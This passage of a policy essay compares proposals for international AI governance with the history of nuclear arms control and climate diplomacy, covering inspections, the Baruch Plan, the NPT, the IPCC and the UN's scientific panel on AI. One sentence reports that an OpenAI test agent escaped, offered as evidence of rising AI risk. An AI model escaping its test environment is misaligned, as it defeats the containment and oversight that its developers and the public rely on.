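Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could monitor without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Other scholars put more blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic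 hardliners object because the inspections on offer are too weak to reassure them.

For AI the trade-off could be severe. An inspector in a data centre might learn how a rival's best models work, what its armed forces use them for and where an attack would do most damage. The inspector might also be able to copy a model, which makes theft a bigger worry than at a missile base. These risks favour limits that each side can check from outside, such as a cap on the size of data centres, though this would be crude because the same buildings also serve ordinary customers.

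Baker is more hopeful because rivals have handled similar problems before. In New START inspections, a soft cover hid the design of a missile's warheads while inspectors counted them. An AI equivalent would prove what a chip has done without exposing the model, but researchers have not yet finished building one.

### The 2023 objections and how they have aged

In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) rejected the idea of an IAEA for AI soon after that idea became popular. Chatham House published the paper, and three years later published Yvette Cooper's essay. Afina and Lewis argued that a bomb needs special materials, which inspectors can detect even in tiny traces, whereas AI is software with countless uses and would be "difficult, if not impossible, to contain", especially when developers publish it. They also wrote that there was "no hard scientific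 evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk" from AI, and that such fears drew attention away from harm to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. They preferred to borrow ideas for governing AI from medicines regulators and the climate panel.

Baker had reached a more optimistic conclusion two months earlier, in work done mainly as a contractor for OpenAI. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main obstacles to AI inspections (secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedents) would each become no worse than one that states overcame for nuclear weapons. States would need to prepare a secure and affordable way to check chips without exposing secrets, and a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later. This argument doesn't depend on AI being like uranium. It covers only rules on training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, while Afina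 and Lewis's objections are mostly about controlling AI after it has spread, so both could be right.

The claim about evidence has weakened most. Since it was made, tests have left companies unable to rule out that AI could help with biological weapons, and OpenAI's test agent has escaped. The 2026 safety report also has much broader backing than the warnings Afina and Lewis were answering. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, according to Bengio and colleagues. There is now solid evidence of AI abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, though not of a route to human extinction. Governments still don't agree about the danger of AI the way they agreed about the danger of the bomb after 1945. A treaty would have a better chance if it began with a harm that most of them already recognize, such as AI-assisted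 biological weapons.

The objection that AI lacks a physical bottleneck has also weakened, at least for frontier training. Epoch AI traced more than three-quarters of AI chips to their owners with no power to inspect, and American export controls have slowed the spread of the best chips, despite some smuggling. But developers have published increasingly capable models, so the argument that AI is hard to contain is stronger than it was in 2023.

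Afina and Lewis also made the nuclear side of the comparison look more clear-cut than it is. They wrote that fewer than 100 nuclear weapons could destroy the conditions for human life, but the Rutgers team's model of a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs predicts a vast famine that falls far short of ending humanity. They named Iraq as the one exception to the IAEA's success, but Baker lists several countries whose secret facilities the agency missed.

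Baker recommends starting with a modest inspection system for AI, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. But the IAEA gained its widest powers only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb without inspectors noticing. This suggests that governments might not strengthen a modest AI system until it fails.

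## Did Hiroshima lead to binding rules on nuclear weapons?

Yvette Cooper's warning depends on the claim that governments agreed to rules on nuclear weapons only after they had seen Hiroshima. She is right that the rules came afterwards, but governments took a long time to agree to them.

| Agreement | Date | Years after 1945 | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 1957 | 12 | Promoted nuclear power and inspected some civilian plants |
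| Hotline | June 1963 | 18 | Linked Washington and Moscow directly |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | 18 | Banned tests in the air, in space and under water |
| NPT | 1968 | 23 | Barred most states from getting the bomb |
| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | 27 | Capped American and Soviet missile launchers and missile defences |

Anyone who argues that the bombing caused these agreements has to explain why they took so long, and why the first serious attempt at control, made within a year of Hiroshima, failed completely.

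### The plans of 1946

A few people wanted an agreement before anyone had used the bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on controlling the weapon. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the meeting with Roosevelt mainly led him to see Bohr as a possible security risk.

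Hiroshima changed what governments were willing to discuss. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it the next month, less than six months after the bombing. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons for this openness. People expected the next big war to destroy whole cities, and the scientists who had built the bomb were campaigning for control. But World War II had also just discredited ordinary politics, and the United States was already founding new international institutions. An AI disaster might frighten people as much as the bomb did, but it would probably not come at the end of a world war, with governments already rebuilding the international order.

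In March 1946, consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the State Department. Because they believed inspections alone could not work, they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, which would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still operate power plants under licence, using fuel the authority supplied.

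The consultants also planned for the authority's collapse. It would spread its plants across several countries so that no government would be left with all of them. They were less careful about the fuel, which they hoped to "denature" by mixing in another form of the element to make it unsuitable for weapons. Other scientists soon pointed out that this was impractical.

Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in its history of the episode that the plan relied on openness and cooperation with Moscow, not on immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American proposal, changed that. He introduced his version on 14 June 1946 with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, which no country could veto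 in the Security Council. His version would also have returned mining and refining to private companies, and he wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan that took the opposite approach. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay.

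At the end of December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not control Soviet uranium without Soviet consent, so everyone understood the abstentions as a veto.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The hardest problem with Baruch's plan was the order of the steps. The Soviet Union would first reveal where its uranium was and how far its scientists had got. The United States would give up its bombs last, and could keep making them in the meantime. If the United States withdrew after the first step, it would keep its arsenal and have a list of Soviet targets. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

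Gromyko's proposed sequence had the same flaw in reverse. The United States would have had to destroy its weapons within months and then trust that nobody was secretly building new ones. It is hard to find a sequence that protects both sides when only one has the bomb. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet plants to attack, the dilemma that Coe and Vaynman later formalized.

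Moscow also had reason to think the plan would make American superiority permanent. The United States and its allies then dominated the UN, and a Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation expected that the controlling body would "in reality, probably" be American. Even if Washington had handed over every bomb, American engineers would still have known how to make them. *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), a RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews, treats this as the main reason for the Soviet refusal.

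Secrecy made the Americans less willing to compromise. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. Two of the government's senior science advisers had estimated in 1944 that a rival could catch up in four. Because Groves controlled the information, officials accepted his estimate, and those who expected a long monopoly saw little need to trade it away. Most of them also didn't know how few bombs the country had. A military plan of January 1946 was based on an arsenal of 196 bombs when there were about seven. Truman himself was shocked to learn in 1947 how small the arsenal was.

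Baruch and Gromyko argued most about the veto, although it was the least important issue. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, up to declaring war, whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch had told the American public that the veto was vital, so he had little room to compromise on it.

Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation suggests that a fairer plan might have had a chance. Zaidi and Dafoe are more pessimistic and call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. In their account, Stalin committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and would not accept foreign inspectors. By the middle of 1946 Truman's officials had lost hope too, and both governments kept talking mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal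 military strength on the two sides, could have changed the result.

Their case is stronger, though they admit that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. It has support from Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1972 study, *The Baruch Plan*, is more favorable to the American side, calling the plan "an early, serious attempt" at control. Both views can be right, because Oppenheimer's group believed in international control but several of the later negotiators did not.

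The bombing also worked directly against agreement. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union sped up its bomb project and Britain restarted its own. The shock made drastic ideas respectable, including attacking the rival. In the United States, fear of a Soviet bomb led some people to recommend war. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or lose its atomic plants to American bombs. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, known for his pacifism, argued for threatening war as part of a plan for peace.

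### From the Soviet test to the IAEA

The Soviet Union surprised most American planners by testing its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The United States responded with the hydrogen bomb, which it first tested in 1952, the same year the UN dissolved its atomic energy commission. The two countries' combined arsenal grew from fewer than 20 warheads in 1947, all of them American, to more than 10,000 by 1959.

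In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower gave up on international ownership and instead proposed that governments give some of their nuclear material to a new agency, which would help other countries use it for power, farming and medicine. The agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957. The forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* fairly describes it as much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946. In its early years the IAEA inspected only the projects it had helped with and the plants that governments chose to submit, and it had no power over anyone's weapons.

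The first delay in the table, 12 years, therefore makes the claim that Hiroshima led to rules look stronger than it is. The agency spread nuclear technology as well as monitoring it, and its founders had accepted that the great powers would keep their bombs.

### Fallout, Cuba and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat and its crew of 23, one of whom died that September. Within about a year and a half, more than 30 million people in Japan, about a third of the population, signed petitions against nuclear weapons. Elsewhere, parents learned that strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, was collecting in milk and children's teeth.

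The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a test ban in 1958 and stopped testing while they talked. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States soon followed.

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the two governments were close to nuclear war. One of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link that has since become a model for a channel on AI incidents. On 5 August, the day before the eighteenth anniversary of Hiroshima, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

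The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water came nine months after the Cuban crisis. The crisis seems to have made the leaders want an agreement more, but the treaty's text came from five years of negotiation. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, Britain and the United States had proposed a draft ban on tests in the same three places, and the Soviet Union had rejected it.

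Because the protests were about fallout, the treaty let underground tests continue, which put little radiation into the air. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty was a great success at reducing the fallout that put strontium in milk, but it did very little to slow the arms race.

The difficulty of detecting tests explains the same gap. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963, Washington and Moscow were divided on a ban covering all tests only by how many site visits a year foreign inspectors could make to find out whether a tremor had been an earthquake or a bomb. The Americans wanted seven visits and the Soviets offered three. Neither side compromised, so they banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory.

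### The treaties of 1968 and 1972

The same year, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, warned Kennedy that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists them as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Neither superpower wanted that, so they formed what the magazine calls a "tacit partnership" to prevent it. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965, and the NPT opened for signature in July 1968.

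Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to get them, in return for access to civilian nuclear power and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, only China and probably Israel had the bomb by 1973. India and South Africa built it later, and the other four never did. The treaty was part of the reason, but American promises to defend West Germany and Japan probably mattered at least as much in those two cases.

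In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. SALT I froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The ABM Treaty restricted each country to two small sites for shooting missiles down. It limited defences because if one side could block most incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through, and in a crisis the protected side might be tempted to strike first. Each government accepted that its own cities would stay exposed so that neither would gain by attacking.

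Satellites let each country check these limits without sending inspectors into the other. By the late 1960s both could photograph each other's missile silos from orbit, and in the agreements each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads, and the United States had already begun to put three warheads on one missile. Both arsenals kept growing for more than a decade. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, cites SALT as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate when their survival is at stake. They can, but in this case their cooperation made the arms buildup more predictable without stopping it.

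### Which explanation fits best?

Each of the later agreements has its own most likely cause:

| Possible cause | What it explains well | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Fear after Cuba | The hotline, and the timing of the test ban | Why the test ban repeated an earlier draft |
| Fallout and protest | Why the ban covered tests in the air | Why testing resumed in 1961 despite the protests |
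| Mutual vulnerability | The NPT, SALT I and the ABM Treaty | Why arms control has lapsed while both sides remain vulnerable |
| Better detection | Why states banned or capped only what they could monitor | Why governments wanted any limits at all |

Mutual vulnerability probably contributed the most to the treaties that restricted weapons. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from everyone else. Mutual vulnerability also removed the worst obstacle of 1946, because when both sides have thousands of weapons, neither has to disarm first and a small amount of cheating gains very little. The limits they could agree on then depended on which violations they could detect.

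Hiroshima's contribution is hard to separate from that of later events, because the fears they raised built on it. The Japanese petitioners of 1954 already knew what a nuclear weapon could do, as did Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The bombing may have made the treaties easier to reach two decades later, but we can't test this because we have no history without Hiroshima to compare it with.

On this evidence, a disaster is unlikely to produce a treaty quickly. The two fastest agreements followed a crisis in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, and diplomats already had a text on the subject of one of them. This partly supports Cooper's advice to start early, since a sudden scare helps most when governments have already done the negotiating. It gives less support to her hope that the United States will agree to rules on frontier AI while it believes it is ahead. American officials believed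 they were ahead on the bomb in 1946, and they had little interest in bargaining.

### Rules made before a disaster

Cooper also argues that governments can make rules without waiting for a catastrophe. They have done so several times, including twice for nuclear weapons.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and on the Moon, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans fixing them to the ocean floor beyond a coastal strip. No country had done either, and military planners had little interest in doing so. A missile on the ground is cheaper than a bomb in orbit and easier to control. A submarine can move to avoid being found, unlike a launcher fixed to the seabed. The Seabed Treaty does not restrict submarines, and the superpowers would not have signed it if it had.

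The United States and the Soviet Union read the space treaty's ban narrowly when a government wanted something close to the banned weapon. The Soviet Union tested the treaty's limits by deploying a missile that could send a warhead part of the way round the Earth before bringing it down, and the United States accepted that a weapon that did not complete an orbit was not "in orbit".

The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention forbids states to use the weather or other natural processes as a weapon. It was not purely preventive, because American aircraft had already seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam from 1967 to 1972 to lengthen the rainy season and turn enemy supply routes to mud. The operation caused a scandal when it became public, but it was not a catastrophe and had not worked especially well. The convention covers only widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, so a small operation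 of this kind might still be legal.

Blinding lasers are a better example for Cooper, because armies were close to having them. By 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable laser that could damage eyes at long range, and the American army was developing its own. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against such weapons by describing what it would mean for thousands of young soldiers to come home blind. The United States dropped its opposition to a ban, and in October 1995 states adopted a protocol that prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently. But states gave up little. The protocol permits the lasers that armies constantly use for aiming and measuring distance, even if they sometimes blind people by accident, and soldiers had many other ways to stop an enemy.

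These rules banned almost nothing that states wanted. Two further cases suggest that a government that wants a weapon may evade or break the rule against it. In 1899 the European powers agreed not to use shells whose purpose was to spread poison gas, years before any army had a serious gas weapon. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres and argued that cylinders were not shells. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the convention against biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and then secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme.

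An early ban can still be worth having. States give up little by agreeing to it before anyone has built factories or careers around the weapon, and it makes changing their minds later more awkward. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied it and vetoed a Security Council resolution on the subject, but did not claim a right to put nuclear weapons in orbit.

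Governments had little interest in putting nuclear weapons on the seabed, whereas governments and companies want frontier AI more than almost any other technology. The preventive bans are therefore a weak precedent for a general limit on AI development. They are a better precedent for narrow rules against things no major government is keen to do, such as letting software decide to launch a nuclear weapon. China and the United States have already said that humans should make that decision.

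### The nuclear treaties in 2026

The agreements that make Cooper's comparison appealing have weakened. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this mainly to the war in Ukraine and American worries that an arsenal sized to match Russia's would be too small now that China is expanding its own.

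Other nuclear powers are also putting more effort into deterrence than into limits. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and use it to help protect the rest of Europe. In July China tested a missile over the Pacific, only its third such test ever and its second in two years.

The NPT remains in force, but its members, who meet roughly every five years to review it, can no longer agree on a joint statement. On 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that they had not reached consensus on an eight-page final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to one paragraph, which said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." The American delegation insisted on the paragraph,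 while Iran rejected it and objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

The 2026 conference was the third in a row to fail. In 2022 Russia had objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it was occupying, and in 2015 the United States had blocked a plan for a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each conference failed over a single regional dispute, and concludes that the meetings should not focus on such disputes. Asagiri (2026), in *Hiroshima’s Question*, thinks the dispute over Iran exposed a deeper break in the 1968 bargain, because the nuclear powers never fully kept their side. The mayor of Hiroshima mentioned the failure at the start of the city's peace declaration in August 2026.

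Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The state news agency RIA Novosti reported in June that Russia's foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy. The ministry has a point legally, since a missing document changes nobody's obligations, but Viet has the better case politically. The states without nuclear weapons have kept their promise for more than half a century partly because they expected something in return, and three conferences have now given them nothing they can cite. In November Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found disagreements over disarmament, the spread of weapons and civilian nuclear power, the three parts of the bargain.

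Perry World House doubts that governments can rebuild the old treaty system, which two superpowers designed for themselves, now that there are three leading nuclear powers with unsettled disputes in several regions. It sees more promise in small agreements to keep AI from making nuclear war more likely, an area where cooperation has already made modest progress.

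## What does the comparison with climate change add?

Nearly every country takes part in climate negotiations, because nearly all of them emit greenhouse gases and all are affected by warming. Climate diplomacy is therefore a better guide than nuclear arms control to the parts of the AI problem that two powers can't settle between themselves.

### Who pays for restraint

Suppose that cutting emissions costs a state 10 and prevents 100 of damage around the world, of which 1 would have fallen on that state. The world gains 90 but the state loses 9, so it will not act alone. If 100 identical states all make the cut, each pays 10, avoids 100 of damage and ends up 90 better off. But any one of them would do better still by leaving the cuts to the other 99, because it would avoid 99 of damage and pay nothing. Economists call this free-riding. A treaty removes the temptation only if staying out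 or cheating costs a state more than 9.

When American agencies assess a new regulation, they put a dollar value on the harm from each tonne of carbon dioxide. Under Barack Obama, they counted harm anywhere in the world and arrived at about $50. In 2017 the first Trump administration told them to count mainly harm inside the United States, and the figure fell to about $7, or about $1 if they gave less weight to future harm.

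Some AI safety work has the same structure. The developer and its home country bear the cost of testing a model or delaying its release, while people benefit in every country where criminals might have misused it. The United Nations panel on AI found that poorer countries are less able to withstand misuse, so they have the most to gain. Models also give unsafe answers more often in languages with little written material online, so a developer that tests mainly in English leaves people elsewhere exposed to part of the risk.

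But the countries that would have to act on AI are much larger than the state in the example. The panel reports that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15 per cent. The two countries produce roughly two-fifths of the world's economic output, so they would suffer much of any worldwide harm. If the state in the example received 25 of the 100 instead of 1, it would gain 15 by acting alone. Free-riding is therefore a weak explanation for American reluctance to restrain AI, and fear that China would take the lead is a better one. Cutting emissions has never carried a military risk of that kind.

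Carbon dioxide does damage by accumulating, so every tonne avoided helps a little, whatever other countries do. The risk of AI accidents can add up in a similar way. If ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, the annual chance of at least one accident is 9.6 per cent. If nine of them reduce their risk to 0.1 per cent and the tenth does nothing, the total falls to 1.9 per cent. An agreement that leaves out one developer is still well worth having, unless that developer is the most reckless or the most advanced.

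By contrast, if nine developers keep a dangerous AI model private and the tenth publishes one just as capable, anyone can download it, and the restraint of the other nine has achieved very little. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes global problems that depend on everyone's combined effort, such as climate change, from those that depend on the weakest link. His example of a weakest-link problem is eradicating a disease, which can fail because of one country.

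The poorest countries also want different things from the two negotiations. Small island states ask the big emitters to emit less, while in the talks on AI, developing countries mostly ask for more of the technology. Rein Tammsaar, an Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva, told Kawamori that these countries fear falling so far behind that they can never catch up. According to a count cited by the UN panel, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Even when people in those countries can use AI, it may work badly for them. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

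A worldwide AI agreement would therefore probably have to offer access to AI in return for accepting safety rules, much as the NPT offered nuclear power. António Guterres has begun to organise the access. By July 2026, more than 20 countries had backed his proposed network for sharing AI skills, according to Johnson. Guterres also pointed out that AI adds to climate change directly. He said data centres could use more electricity than all but five countries by 2030, and asked companies to run them all on renewable energy by then.

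### Two panels of scientists

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was the part of climate governance that politicians most wanted to copy for AI in 2023. Two UN agencies founded it in 1988, and its reports are supposed to inform policy without recommending any.

The IPCC's 195 member governments have a lot of control over its work. They agree the outline of each report, comment on drafts and then meet the authors to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the full report, but they can't force governments to accept a sentence. The draft summary on cutting emissions included charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, but diplomats removed them in Berlin in 2014. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

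In return, negotiators get a text that their own governments have accepted. A government that has approved a sentence about sea levels can't easily dispute it at the next climate conference, though it may still try. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" the report.

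The need for consensus also makes the IPCC slow and easy to obstruct. Its recent assessment cycles have lasted about six and a half years, according to Climate Analytics (2025). In October 2026, in Addis Ababa, governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when to publish the next three reports (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). They disagree about whether all three should come out before the second "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables still under discussion. Under the slowest, the report on cutting emissions would appear in July 2029, more than half a year after the review ends.

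Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the IPCC's reports in time to use them. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want a longer schedule, which they say would protect scientific rigour and let more countries take part (Jayanta Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). The argument has some force, because a ministry with few staff needs a long time to go through thousands of pages. But a major oil exporter also has something to gain from a review that lacks the latest evidence.

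On 4 December governments agreed the IPCC's 2027 budget, less than a month before the existing one ran out, and put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. According to the official announcement, the IPCC could continue its work. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the IPCC's physical science group, called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading".

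An AI panel could not work at this pace. One study that the UN panel cites found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over six and a half years, that rate would multiply the length by between 2,000 and 740,000. The trend may not last that long, but even one year of it would make the tasks three to eight times longer.

The UN panel's founding resolution, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), therefore calls for an annual report, with short briefs in between. The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Like the IPCC, they assess existing research and may not prescribe policy, but governments don't have to approve what they write, as they do with IPCC reports.

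This independence was controversial. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Oweke writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments also could not agree on detailed working rules, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel to write the rules itself.

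| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 195 governments; hundreds of scientists write the reports | 40 experts |
| Main report | Every six to seven years | Every year |
| Government approval | Line by line for the summary | None |
| Working rules | Governments decide | The panel decides |
| Use to negotiators | Findings that governments have already accepted | Recent findings that no government can block |
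| Main weakness | A few governments can delay it | A government can ignore it more easily |
| United States in 2026 | Has announced that it will leave | Voted against appointing the members |

A panel that is independent of governments may still be influenced by companies. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, note that the panel has named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but has not disclosed how much each gave or what interests individual members have. Tucker and colleagues don't see this as evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They also object that the panel published a broad consensus without showing where its members disagreed, and that it criticises developers for testing their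 own models but relies on the results of those tests.

The panel could fix most of these problems by publishing more about how it works, but its dependence on developers for information will be harder to fix. Climate scientists can check one another's conclusions against public temperature records and satellite data. Much of the best information about frontier AI belongs to the companies that build it, and the panel has no power to make them share it.

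The panel's members describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to decide well but may get it too late. When the panel published its first report, Guterres's answer to governments was "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026).

The American government rejects the panel. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 without a vote, but the following February the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the list of members. The list passed by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American representative calling the panel and its companion dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

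Governments will have one chance in 2027 to give the panel's work more political weight. The chairs of the second AI dialogue, in New York that May, must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These understandings would be soft law at most.

### Climate change in the Security Council

Scientists and officials compared climate change with nuclear war almost four decades before Yvette Cooper compared AI with Hiroshima. In June 1988 more than 300 of them met in Toronto at a conference called *The Changing Atmosphere: Implications for Global Security*. Their closing statement described an uncontrolled experiment on the planet whose consequences might be "second only to a global nuclear war". They asked governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. In 1992 governments adopted a treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change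 (UNFCCC). It set no binding limit on any country's emissions, and by 2005 the world's emissions had risen by about a third.

Margaret Beckett, then Britain's foreign secretary, brought climate change to the Security Council for its first debate on the subject on 17 April 2007. She told the Council that it was a matter of "collective security in a fragile and increasingly interdependent world". The day before, she had given a lecture in New York called "The Gathering Storm", Winston Churchill's phrase for the years when Britain was slow to respond to Nazi Germany. Like Cooper, she used the memory of the Second World War to argue for acting early.

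Speakers from 55 countries took part. Pakistan, on behalf of a large bloc of developing countries, objected that the Council was intruding on the work of UN bodies in which every country has a seat. China said the Council lacked the expertise. Papua New Guinea, speaking for Pacific island states, disagreed with both and said small islands faced dangers as serious as guns and bombs. The debate ended without a resolution or an agreed statement. Ten weeks later a new prime minister replaced Beckett, much as Andy Burnham moved Cooper in 2026.

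Although climate change threatens poor countries most, many of them objected because they were concerned about the Council's power. It can impose sanctions, authorise force and pass decisions that bind every UN member, which makes it the quickest route to binding rules in international law. In 2004 it required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, without a negotiated treaty. But only 15 countries sit on the Council, and the five permanent members can veto measures that go against their interests.

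In July 2011, under Germany's presidency, the Council agreed on a cautious statement that climate change might, in the long run, worsen existing threats to peace. It has also mentioned the destabilising effects of warming in resolutions on places including Iraq and several African countries, according to PBS.

Ireland and Niger tried to go further in 2021 with the first resolution on climate security as a subject in its own right. The draft was still modest. According to Crisis Group, it focused on improving the UN's analysis of how climate change contributes to instability, and asked for a report by December 2023. Peacekeepers would have received training on climate risks "within existing resources", according to the draft text quoted in The Wire. Ireland and Niger also dropped a request that the secretary-general consider appointing a special representative, hoping to win over China, India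 and Russia. Russia instead circulated a statement limited to the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, according to Security Council Report (2021).

On 13 December 2021, twelve Security Council members voted for the resolution, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. Russia's vote was a veto, so the resolution failed even though 113 countries had sponsored it (Security Council Report, *S/2021/990*, 2021).

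Vassily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, objected to a "generic, automatic connection between climate change and international security", according to The Independent's *Russia vetoes first-of-its-kind UN resolution linking climate change with security*. Russia also argued that the connection had too little evidence behind it. India objected on grounds of fairness as well as procedure. It considered the Council the wrong place to discuss either climate action or climate justice, according to Bose (2021) in *India, Russia vote against linking climate change with security issues*. China, like India, wanted the subject to stay with the wider UN membership. Goswami (2021), in *Russia blocks UN resolution on climate change fearing unwarranted western intervention*, called "securitise" an "ominous term" with unclear implications.

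After 14 years of debate, the argument that climate change is a security issue had led to a draft resolution about reports and training. The draft would not have required any country to cut its emissions, but it still failed.

### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

Governments did agree binding environmental rules over the same decades, but elsewhere and for other reasons.

| Treaty | What it requires | Who has to act | Result |
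|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Fixed cuts in listed chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Every party, with extra time for developing countries | Almost complete phase-out |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Fixed limits on greenhouse gas emissions | Industrialised countries | Those that stayed in complied; world emissions kept rising |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Each party must set targets and report on them, but need not meet them | Every party | Projected warming has fallen, but remains above the agreement's goal |

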